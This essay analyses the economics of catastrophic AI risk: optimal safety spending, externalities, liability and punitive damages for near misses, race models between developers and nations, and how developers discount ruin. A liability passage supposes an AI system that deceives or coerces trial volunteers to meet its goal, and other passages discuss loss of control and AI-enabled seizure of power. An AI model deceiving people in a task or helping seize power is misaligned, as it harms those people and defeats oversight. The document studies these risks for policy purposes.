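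The answer is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The figure is so high because avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million, and American GDP per person is about $85,000. Jones compares this spending with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent and gave up about 4 per cent of GDP.

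Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. For example, with the other baseline values unchanged, a risk of 0.1 per cent would not justify any spending.

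This result gives some support to the view that self-preservation is a strong motive, because even a society that cared nothing for its descendants would have good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. But the representative person in the model decides for everyone. When this person spends 15.8 per cent of their income, so does the whole population, and each person's contribution protects everyone else.

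A developer spending its own money on reducing the risk would receive only a small share of the benefit. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case produces about three dollars of benefit, spread over the whole population. A group with a tenth of the population and ordinary incomes would pay the full dollar and get back about 30 cents. However clearly it understood the danger, it would spend nothing unless it cared about other people or could get them to contribute. A company with a few thousand employees would get back almost nothing. Jones says that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities", and asks whether governments should tax the chips used in AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

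The people with the most to lose may not have been born yet. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh points out that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Jones adds future people to his model cautiously, counting only as many of them as there are people alive now and valuing each life at twice the remaining life of a typical American adult. Average optimal spending then rises from 8.1 to 18.4 per cent of GDP, and the share of runs in which optimal spending is zero falls from 33.1 to 15.0 per cent.

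Counting future people raises the social cost of extinction but not the developer's private cost, which widens the gap between the developer and society. The member of the public in the table gains 10 and would accept a 9.1 per cent risk. If this person also counted a loss of 900 on behalf of future generations, the threshold would fall to 1.0 per cent. Future people might also gain from AI, and if their gain were 40, the threshold would rise to 4.8 per cent, the same as the executive's. But they would probably still get most of that gain if people waited and built the system more safely. People alive today lose the most from a delay because they may die before the cures arrive.

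People disagree about whether future people should count in this way. On a strict "person-affecting" view, which Leigh's lecture also describes, extinction harms the people who die, but it can't harm people who never come to exist. Someone who holds that view could still think developers take too much risk with everyone alive today. An executive who rejects the view might care deeply about future generations, and would then share some of their loss.

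### Catastrophes that the developer would survive

The argument so far assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone at once. Grace notes that extinction could instead come decades after the decisions that caused it. An older investor might then collect profits for thirty years and lose only the last few years of life. Since the gain arrives whether or not the catastrophe follows, this investor would accept any risk below *b*/*L*, which is 25 per cent for a gain of 5 and a remaining loss of 20.

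A loss of control may be similar. Grace gives the example of an AI system that mines coal very aggressively. The system could be useful to a coal company's owners for years. It could harm them, along with everyone else, only if it later gained enough resources and control to mine on a destructive scale. If the owners still lived comfortably after that, like the investor who cared more about comfort than control, their loss might be well short of 100.

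In other cases the developer might benefit. In the lecture on the Australian Treasury website, Leigh raises the possibility that a company or government with AI far beyond human level could gain such an overwhelming advantage that competition, elections and negotiation stop working. Some humans would still control the future, so this is not quite disempowerment in the sense used here, though most people would notice little difference. For whoever ended up in charge, the "loss" would be a gain, and the formula would give no level of risk at which they should stop. Their AI would also be doing exactly what they wanted. This is an extreme version of the standard externality, the coal plant, and better control of the AI would make it worse.

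That applies only to the people who would hold the power. Most of a company's staff and investors would lose their political influence like everyone else, and might refuse to help if they expected this.

Suppose a company's AI causes a disaster short of extinction that kills a million people. That is one person in 8,000, so the executives would probably survive. Courts could make the company pay, but only until its money ran out. If it had $200 billion, including insurance, and each death counted as $10 million, the company would pay 2 per cent of the $10 trillion harm. If the disaster killed ten million people, the company would pay the same $200 billion, which would be 0.2 per cent of the harm.

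Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which studied what happens when people or firms cannot fully pay for the harm they are liable for. Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause will take part in a risky activity too often, because they weigh its benefits against only the harm they could pay for. In an essay for Noema, Weil argues that once an AI disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much larger the disaster gets. In the example above, a safety measure that reduced the deaths from ten million to one million would save the company nothing in damages.

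Insurance would not raise the limit by much. Weil believes policies currently cover at most about $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the regulators' rate.

The argument that the developer would share the harm is weakest for smaller disasters. Extinction would kill the developer's own staff, but in a disaster that killed a million people, they might lose only their company. A developer that took care only because its staff feared for their own lives would have little reason to guard against such a disaster.

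### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil wants to use the courts to close this gap. Ordinary damages compensate people for harm they have suffered, so they can't cover a catastrophe that leaves nobody left to sue or nobody able to pay. He proposes charging for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill and sue. The developer did not want this, so the harm to the patients began as a proxy failure. But the developer could not have been sure beforehand that the system would fail in such a limited way. If deploying it carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction,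 Weil would have the company pay one millionth of the cost of human extinction as punitive damages, on top of compensating the patients.

He divides that sum among the people who sue with the formula

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

*N* is the expected harm no court could make the company pay for. *C_P* is the compensation due to one plaintiff, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm the company could expect to cause. *E_P* measures how closely that plaintiff's injury is connected with the larger danger. If precautions that halved the injury would also halve the danger, *E_P* is 1. If they would reduce the danger by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. *E_A* is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

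Using the earlier figures and counting only people now alive, *N* is one millionth of $80 quadrillion, or $80 billion. A patient who suffered 1 per cent of the compensable harm, with an average connection to the larger danger, would receive $800 million. The award is so large because the patient collects on behalf of everyone who might have died.

The company should not be able to avoid punitive damages by fixing only the small failures. If it deceived patients less often without making extinction less likely, it would owe less compensation, but its expected punitive damages would stay the same unless it eliminated the compensable cases altogether. The lawsuits would not have to be frequent, because developers who expected to lose them would take more care from the start.

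The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asks how to tell whether most of the risk comes from externalities or from individual irrationality. Weil grants that liability would do less to change how people behave if they don't believe in the danger, such as Yann LeCun, then at Meta. He would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer who expected to lose money on a system would refuse to cover it, or charge a great deal, even if the developer was sure it was safe. The insurance requirement addresses the knowledge problem that Barnett described, as well as the externality. The announcement of Weil's talk at Harvard College (2026) lists it alongside punitive damages and strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness).

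Weil wants developers to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world. An owner of the world would bear every loss and receive every gain, but liability transfers only the losses to developers. In his $100 billion example, the company would expect to pay $80 billion and earn $50 billion, so it would cancel a project that might be worth trillions to other people. Such cancellations would be less common than this example suggests, because the company could raise its prices, and customers who gained a lot would pay them. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, says that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI. But a company can't charge people who benefit without buying the product.

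The law is a more immediate obstacle. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil explains that American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Constitutional due process also limits their size relative to compensation. If the patient in the example had suffered $1 million of harm, the ratio would be 800 to 1. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to change the rules on their own and puts more hope in legislation.

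He regards strict liability as a more modest request. Under the usual rules, people harmed by an AI system would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count. That is hard when nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Courts already drop this requirement for abnormally dangerous activities, and they could classify some AI development as abnormally dangerous.

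Even with the right laws, someone would have to estimate *N*. Experts disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe from AI in general, let alone from one system at the time of its release. Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, and that regulators would need to know even more because they would have to decide what developers should do about the risk.

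He is more worried about dangers that give no warning. If a system is likely either to behave well or to take control completely, there will be no near miss to sue over, and developers will know that. Despite the formula, they might also learn to prevent the failures that lead to lawsuits without making the systems any safer. One commenter on Weil's post worried that an offender could gain control of the future before the courts finished the case.

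Liability does little to restrain governments, which can exempt themselves and whose officials care more about politics than about paying damages. It would do nothing about a company that had already used its AI to take power. And if one country made its rules strict enough to matter, Weil thinks development might move to another. The first country's courts could still rule against a foreign developer that harmed people there, but would struggle to collect from a company with few assets in the country. He suggests treaties requiring countries to enforce one another's judgments.

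## How racing changes the developer's choice

If only one company can build advanced AI, it can avoid a catastrophe by not building it, but if it has rivals, one of them may build it instead. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, thinks this helps explain the rush towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match the most capable people at almost any mental work. Even if everyone privately thought the rush was mad, nobody would want to slow down alone.

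Barnett disagreed in a May 2025 comment on the essay. He had already argued that developers would die in an extinction too, and he added that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and new medicines, would extend far beyond the winning company. He therefore saw no trap in which each company gains by going ahead at the others' expense. He thought companies appear to be racing only because they disagree about the risks and benefits. He based this on Jones's work on growth and extinction, but that work considers a single decision-maker with no rivals.

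### Counting only the added risk

A reply to Barnett on the forum described how a developer might think instead. If AI kills everyone, the developer is "just as dead either way", whether the AI was its own or a rival's. It may also believe its rivals are at least as dangerous as it is. So it counts only the risk it adds to the risk that would exist without it.

The executive in the earlier table gained 5 from success, lost 100 in a catastrophe, and so refused any risk above 4.8 per cent. Suppose a rival is about to launch a system with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that whoever launches first determines the outcome. The executive's company could launch first with a hastier system that has a 13 per cent chance. The executive loses 10 on average by staying out, but only 8.65 by going first, because the 87 per cent chance of gaining 5 outweighs the extra risk. The executive therefore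 launches, taking nearly three times the highest risk they would have accepted without a rival.

In general, if the rival's system carries a risk *r*, the executive's threshold rises from *b*/(*b* + *L*) to (*b* + *rL*)/(*b* + *L*), which is 14.3 per cent here. The rival can then reason likewise about the executive's company. If two developers start at 4.8 per cent and take turns raising the risk as far as each will tolerate, they reach 9.3 per cent after the second step and 38.6 per cent after the tenth. Each step looks as worthwhile as the original gamble did. The risk in a real race might not rise so far, since this calculation assumes that taking the extra risk always guarantees victory. It could also start higher if one company were unusually relaxed about the danger.

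The value of winning depends on what happens to the loser. According to the same reply, a company whose models are a few months behind might lose money on them while the leader earns large margins. Some founders also fear what a rival would do with the power AGI could bring. Barnett thought most executives were more conventional and just wanted profits and market share. He accepted that competition gives companies a reason to take more risk and that AI would probably progress more slowly without it. But he doubted that the best pace for society was much slower than the actual one. He added that slowing down can have externalities too, because a politician who restricts AI may get the credit while the delay harms the whole world.

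He also suggested a test. Companies that felt trapped in a race would lobby for rules to slow everyone down, while going as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of none that did so, though in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for pacing frontier AI development.

### Why the size of the catastrophe can drop out

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be very powerful, and a team can improve its chances by skimping on safety. More teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another, possibly because a team that knows it is only slightly behind also knows that cutting safety slightly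 could put it in front.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which the size of the catastrophe makes no difference at all to when the players deploy. There are two identical players, mainly representing the United States and China. The one that deploys AGI first is the leader, and pays a cost *I* to do so. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the other player, the follower, receives a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. More time spent on safety research raises *π*, quickly at first and then more slowly. On average, the players can expect:

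Leader: *π*(1 − *S*)*V* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *πSV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both lines contain the same loss, (1 − *π*)*D*, because the follower suffers the leader's catastrophe too, so that loss cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *π*(1 − 2*S*)*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

The table below uses invented numbers. The AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 9, and the follower gets no share of the prize. Each row gives the smallest prize that would justify deploying.

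| Reason to deploy | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 10 | 10 |
| The leader expects to gain overall | 21.1 | 121.1 |
| The two players together expect to gain | 32.2 | 232.2 |

If the prize is worth 15 and a catastrophe would cost each player 100, the leader expects to lose 5.5 and the follower expects to lose 10. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If the catastrophe would cost each player 1,000 instead, they expect to lose 95.5 and 100, and leading is still better by 4.5. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy despite expecting to lose by it the "suicide region". It runs from 10 to 21.1 when a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and its upper end rises to 121.1 when the loss is 1,000.

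The gap between 21.1 and 32.2 comes instead from the externality that even a sole developer creates. A leader that waited until it expected to gain overall would still be ignoring the follower's loss. Tan puts the social cost of a catastrophe at 2*D* because the model contains only two players. If they were companies rather than countries, that sum would leave out almost all of humanity, and counting everyone's losses would raise the prize needed to justify deploying far above 32.2.

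Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive if the other side also holds back, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In the AGI race, waiting protects nobody, because the rival deploys instead and the resulting catastrophe is just as deadly.

But this depends on which alternatives the players compare. Tan compares deploying first with having the rival deploy instead, at the same moment and with the same chance of failure. If a player could get its rival to wait as well, it would be choosing between deploying now and deploying later, after more safety research, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

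Even in Tan's race, the probability of a catastrophe, unlike its size, has some effect on the decision to race, because an unsafe AGI would spoil the prize. If the chance of safety fell from 90 to 60 per cent, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from 10 to 15. So a smaller AI disaster might slow the race slightly if it convinced the players that failure was more likely. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to achieve little unless it also leads governments to change the payoffs.

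A warning could even speed up the race if each player thinks it is the safer of the two, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose one player believes its own AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent. It would expect deploying first to cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 to it if a catastrophe would cost it 100. Since deploying costs only 9, this player would do it even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds similar reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear a catastrophe most may be the most eager to deploy.

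### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan suggests making the leader put a large deposit in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before it deploys AGI. The leader would get the money back after deploying safely, and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader can lose the deposit, so this loss doesn't cancel. Tan calculates that a deposit of 2*D*, which is 200 in the example, would make the leader wait until deploying was good for both players.

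Nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan admits, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some premature deployment. For a disaster that most people would survive, the full deposit, 2*D*, is at least a finite sum that a regulator could aim for.

The deposit might not have to be so large. In Tan's equations, the leader loses it only if its AGI proves unsafe, and the example puts the chance of that at 10 per cent. Under the rule Tan describes, a leader that deployed without a certificate would certainly lose the deposit, so 20 would deter the leader as much as 200 does in the equations.

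Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the deposit doesn't depend on a near miss or a successful lawsuit, but it requires a trustworthy certificate. Tan also warns that a leader who expected to dominate the world might consider the lost money a reasonable price.

For that reason Tan would also give the follower part of the prize, through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to share its gains. In the example, a share of 34.5 per cent makes all three thresholds equal 32.2, so the players race only when deploying is good for both. A worse catastrophe calls for a larger share. At 50 per cent neither player wants to lead, because the leader would bear the cost of deploying and get no more of the prize than the follower. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, since a delay is less harmful than ruin. But the winner would have to keep its promise after gaining enough power to break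 it.

Inspections could help early in the race, because a player that verified its rival was years away from AGI would know it had time to work on safety. Near the end, however, the player behind would learn from the same inspections that it was about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that information can add to the danger. Tan recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, so that losing is less frightening.

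### When a developer's own care matters

In Tan's basic model both players' AGI is equally dangerous, so neither can reduce the risk by being more careful than the other. Suppose instead that two developers each choose to be careful or careless, with invented numbers for the risks and payoffs. A careful winner's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless winner's has a 15 per cent chance. If both developers make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a careless developer beats a careful one 70 per cent of the time. Each developer's payoff is −100 if there is a catastrophe. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets 0.

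When *W* is 30, a developer can expect the following, with the total chance of catastrophe in brackets.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 9.25 (5%) | −3.45 (12%) |
| Developer is careless | 5.85 (12%) | −2.25 (15%) |

For instance, if both developers are careful, each has a 47.5 per cent chance of winning safely, worth 14.25, and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, for an expected payoff of 9.25.

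At this prize, each developer does best by copying the other, which makes this a coordination game. Against a careful rival, a developer expects to gain 9.25 by being careful and 5.85 by being careless. Against a careless rival, it expects to lose 3.45 by being careful and 2.25 by being careless. If both are careless, each expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built the system, even though both understand the odds perfectly and would have preferred mutual care.

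The developers' best choices depend on the size of the prize, *W*. When *W* is below about 21, each developer does best to be careful whatever the other does. Between about 21 and 58, they are in a coordination game, where each does best to match the other. Above 58, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by being careless whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both be careful. At a prize of 80, for example, two careful developers expect 33 each and two careless ones expect 19 each. If only one is careless, it expects 35.6 and the careful one expects 10.8.

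The forum reply's argument about added risk applies here in a weaker form. A developer that becomes careless raises the total chance of catastrophe from 5 to 12 per cent if its rival is careful, but only from 12 to 15 per cent if its rival is already careless. Carelessness therefore seems less harmful when the rival is careless too, but the developer still causes the extra 3 percentage points of risk.

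This is why the size of the catastrophe does not cancel out as it did in Tan's model. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 200 doubles both cutoffs, to about 43 and 117. At a prize of 30, each developer would then be careful even if its rival were careless. Fear for its own survival can restrain a developer during a race, as long as its choices affect whether it survives.

In the coordination game, how much a developer needs to trust its rival depends heavily on the prize. At a prize of 30, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 26 per cent chance that its rival will be. At a prize of 50, that chance would have to be at least 80 per cent. Two developers who both wanted to be careful and would have kept their word could still race because neither was confident enough in the other.

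An agreement would have to do more if the prize were larger. With a prize of 30, neither developer can gain by cheating on a careful rival, so reassurance may be enough. With a prize of 80, cheating gains a developer 2.6, so an agreement would need inspections and penalties. Neither agreement would remove the 5 per cent risk that remains when both developers are careful. Someone who stood to gain little from AI and would accept at most a 1 per cent risk would still want both developers to stop.

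### The case against racing

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a report for the research organisation RAND. As Tan describes their model, the race to AGI starts as a prisoner's dilemma but becomes a coordination game when the danger from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan says his own result differs because his players are already racing and each assumes the other will continue, while theirs are deciding whether to start.

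Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and revise them twice. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Supporters' view | After counting the dangers | After also doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
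| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a shared race because a misaligned AGI is only one of the dangers. Somebody might use an obedient AGI to seize power, or a country might start a war to stop its rival from getting one. Rapid changes might overwhelm institutions one after another, or people might hand over control to AI a little at a time. Making AGI obey its owner would prevent none of these, and some of the remedies, such as treaties and new laws, take time that a race doesn't allow. On the danger of a preventive war, they also cite Katzke and Futerman (2024), who made related criticisms of racing.

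A race would also make safety research less useful. Much of that research tests systems for dangerous abilities, which achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping after a bad result. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one.

Racing alone is less valuable because the winner might not gain the power it expected. A small lead in AI may not be enough to dominate other countries, and a large lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal the leading model, train their own systems on its answers, or sabotage the data centres that run it. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its AI.

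Even with the revised numbers, racing is never the worse choice. It scores the same as restraint if the rival holds back (3 either way) and higher if the rival races (1 rather than 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If that made a shared race worse for a country than letting its rival race alone, the country would do better to hold back even if the rival were certain to race. They don't take a stand on that case because they think no rival is certain to race and a country can affect what its rival does.

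The two-developer game gives some idea of how much the developers' estimates of the risk could matter. If a careless winner had a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 15 per cent, and nothing else changed, each developer would do best to be careful for any prize up to about 67. The prisoner's dilemma would begin only at a prize of 280. Two people could therefore agree about the value of winning and how bad extinction would be, yet disagree about whether to race because one thought carelessness was a little more dangerous.

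It is also not obvious that countries are already racing. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing little in frontier AI, that researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and that anyone could download many advanced models. A country that raced anyway might lead its rival to do the same. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still think China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many Americans, including President Trump, speak as if the race had begun. They add that the United States might lose a race it had provoked.

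Dasdan (2025) argues the opposite in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, claiming that AI developers face a dilemma in which going ahead is always to their advantage. Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons. This is good evidence that rivals escalate when a weapon mainly harms the enemy, but weaker evidence of what they would do with a technology that might kill its own users.

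One proposal for influencing a rival's choice, where that is possible, is for countries to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay such projects, but not permanently, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary. If security improved enough to keep hackers out, the threat would also have to include missile strikes. They prefer international agreements, with inspections to check compliance and penalties, such as severe sanctions, to remove the incentive to cheat.

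Slowing down without an agreement might backfire. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in the discussion of Sharpe's essay that a pause by the United States alone would let China catch up, leaving both countries less time for safety when they needed it most. He supported agreements between governments, which have the power to stop their own companies from racing recklessly. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might instead relax and pause too, might slow down because it had been copying American models, or might gain a large enough lead to be careful. Shulman thought the first and last of these less likely, and expected the gap to narrow even if China slowed down somewhat.

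### Races in the laboratory

Researchers have also turned these races into games for people and AI systems to play. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also gives a higher payoff in that round. The race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The company in front at the end wins 100, or the two share it if they are level.

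The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is the race's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. The loser keeps its smaller earnings however often it chose Unsafe.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing such a race often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. Players who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. This fits the worry that a developer close to losing will be tempted to cut corners, although players who are behind may also differ from those ahead in other ways. In the human study that Pham and colleagues used for comparison, the planned test found no clear difference between the two higher levels of risk.

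Some of this apparent recklessness is sensible play. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with the maximum risk at 90 per cent, two companies that always choose Safe tie and earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and earns about 99 on average. Choosing Unsafe every time against the same cautious rival would earn only about 12 on average. The game rewards being slightly less careful than the other company, which is also the worry in the forum reply.

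Pham and colleagues gave the game to seven AI language models. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to their rival's moves or to falling behind. Some models could recite the rules but were poor at keeping track of the race or calculating payoffs. Changing how the same game was presented could also change how the models played. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the results are weak evidence of what a company's executives would do.

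Neither experiment tested a shared catastrophe. The setback ruins only the winner, much as in the earlier model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where a company that ignores safety may lose its own winnings. A cautious player who loses the prize in these games keeps everything earned along the way, but a cautious developer could still die in a catastrophe that its rival caused.

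## How developers weigh a small chance of ruin

With or without rivals, a developer has to estimate the risk and decide how much ruin would matter to it. Critics often say that AI companies "discount" the danger, which can mean several things. A developer might think a catastrophe is less likely than it is. It might know the odds but care more about the next few years than about later ones. Its founders might accept a large risk because they expect to die anyway and hope AI will extend their lives. Or most developers might judge the odds well, while the one that goes ahead has underestimated them. A mistaken estimate harms the developer by its own standards, whereas a preference for the near future or a wish to live longer is not a mistake, though it may conflict with what other people want.

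### Misjudging the odds

The executive who gained 5 from success and lost 100 in a catastrophe would refuse any risk of catastrophe above 4.8 per cent. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, but the executive believes it is 3 per cent. The executive would then expect an average gain of 1.85 from going ahead, when the true average is a loss of 5.5. The mistake is an internality as well as a danger to everyone else, so the executive would also benefit from having the estimate corrected.

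The risk of extinction is easy to underestimate. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that people tend to dismiss a danger as speculative if it has never happened before, however large it is, and that nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Forecasters also have little reason to predict one. *The Economics of p(doom)*, an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner (2025), repeats a warning that users of the prediction website Metaculus can safely bet on survival because "points won't matter if everybody dies". A company's optimistic forecasts have the same advantage, since no critics would survive to embarrass the company if it were wrong, as they could embarrass a mistaken pessimist.

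In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom worries that motivated reasoning (believing something because you want it to be true) affects Dario Amodei, and suspects that glory and ambition drive him more than money. In a recent essay, Amodei described many ways AI could go badly wrong, but he also said that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily neat theories fail. Haggstrom replies that if laboratory work gives reasons to expect the worst predictions to fail, Amodei should explain those reasons in detail. That is a fair request, but it is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, and Haggstrom also praises him for speaking openly about the risks.

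Motivated reasoning is an error, but a conflict of interests can cause it. An executive who concluded that a product was too dangerous might lose their career, while other people would get nearly all the benefit of that caution. So the executive has a reason not to look closely at the evidence. Barnett proposes more research as the remedy for the knowledge problem, but it would help less here than with an honest mistake, because the executive might find reasons to dismiss the results.

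### Caring more about the near future

Someone who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year values a benefit 30 years away at about 41 per cent of the same benefit today. People discount the future partly because they may not live to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner ask whether it matters if the threat is an ordinary death or human extinction.

In their model, each person has a yearly chance *m* of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), so both dangers have the same effect. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves, in a family whose size stays constant, multiplies it by just 1 − *M*. Births make up for ordinary deaths, so *m* drops out, but *M* remains because extinction would kill the descendants too.

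The table applies these multipliers to a benefit 30 years away, using invented numbers and an ordinary death rate of 2 per cent a year.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Weight given by a selfish person | Weight given by someone who cares equally about descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.40 |

When people think extinction is more likely, they care less about future benefits, including the benefits of work to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner think this paradox helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing such dangers. They make an exception for measures that people believe will work, because these would lower the expected risk and so make people care more about the future again.

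For AI, the exception may matter more than the rule. The selfish person in the table can expect about 50 more years of life if there is no risk of extinction, 34 if the risk is 1 per cent a year, and 20 if it is 3 per cent. Cutting the risk by one percentage point for one year adds about four months at 1 per cent but less than two and a half months at 3 per cent, because a person who survives this year faces more danger later. But eliminating the risk permanently adds 16 years at 1 per cent and 30 years at 3 per cent. People facing Jones's one-time risk likewise had more reason to act when it was larger. The paradox therefore applies mainly to dangers that will return next year whatever anyone does now.

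Impatience can make a developer more cautious or more reckless, because it gives more weight to whatever comes first. In their earlier paper, Growiec and Prettner compare ordinary economic growth with an AI economy that grows by 30 per cent a year. If extinction would happen immediately or not at all, someone who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year would accept a risk of up to 45 per cent. A more patient person, who discounts at 1 per cent, would accept up to 69 per cent, because most of the reward comes later. If extinction were certain but delayed, the impatient person would accept the AI economy if extinction were at least 42 years away, while the patient person would require at least 85 years. An impatient developer is therefore most dangerous when the profits come soon and the harm comes late. If the developer expects to be dead or retired before the harm occurs, its interests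 also conflict with those of younger people.

These figures assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. With a stronger aversion to risk, the 45 per cent falls to about 1 in 100,000. Growiec and Prettner suggest, based on the past business success of the heads of AI companies, that these executives are probably less averse to risk than most people. If so, the executives could disagree sharply with the public about a gamble even if everyone agreed on the odds and was equally patient.

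The size of that disagreement depends heavily on how much people today are assumed to consume, relative to the level at which life is no better than death. The model's results imply that they consume about 47,000 times that level. A very risk-averse person consuming that much already has nearly all the well-being that consumption can provide, so faster growth is worth almost nothing to them. If people started at only ten times that level, the same equations would give an acceptable risk of about 5.5 per cent.

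### People who expect to die anyway

The argument that developers would never risk their own lives assumes they have a safe alternative. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they have none, because everyone alive today will die of something. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, it could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy whenever

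(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Those limits compare launching now with never launching. Waiting might be better than either, because safety research could reduce the risk in the meantime, though some people would die before the launch. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best time to wait under various assumptions, including these:

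| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Initial risk 20%, no discounting | Initial risk 20%, 3% discounting | Initial risk 50%, no discounting | Initial risk 50%, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

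Here too, impatience usually makes people more careful, because they could lose their lives now, while most of the extra centuries are far away. Discounting at 3 per cent a year lowers the 97 per cent limit to about 44 per cent. But if life after superintelligence were much better as well as longer, impatient people would favour an earlier launch to get the better life sooner.

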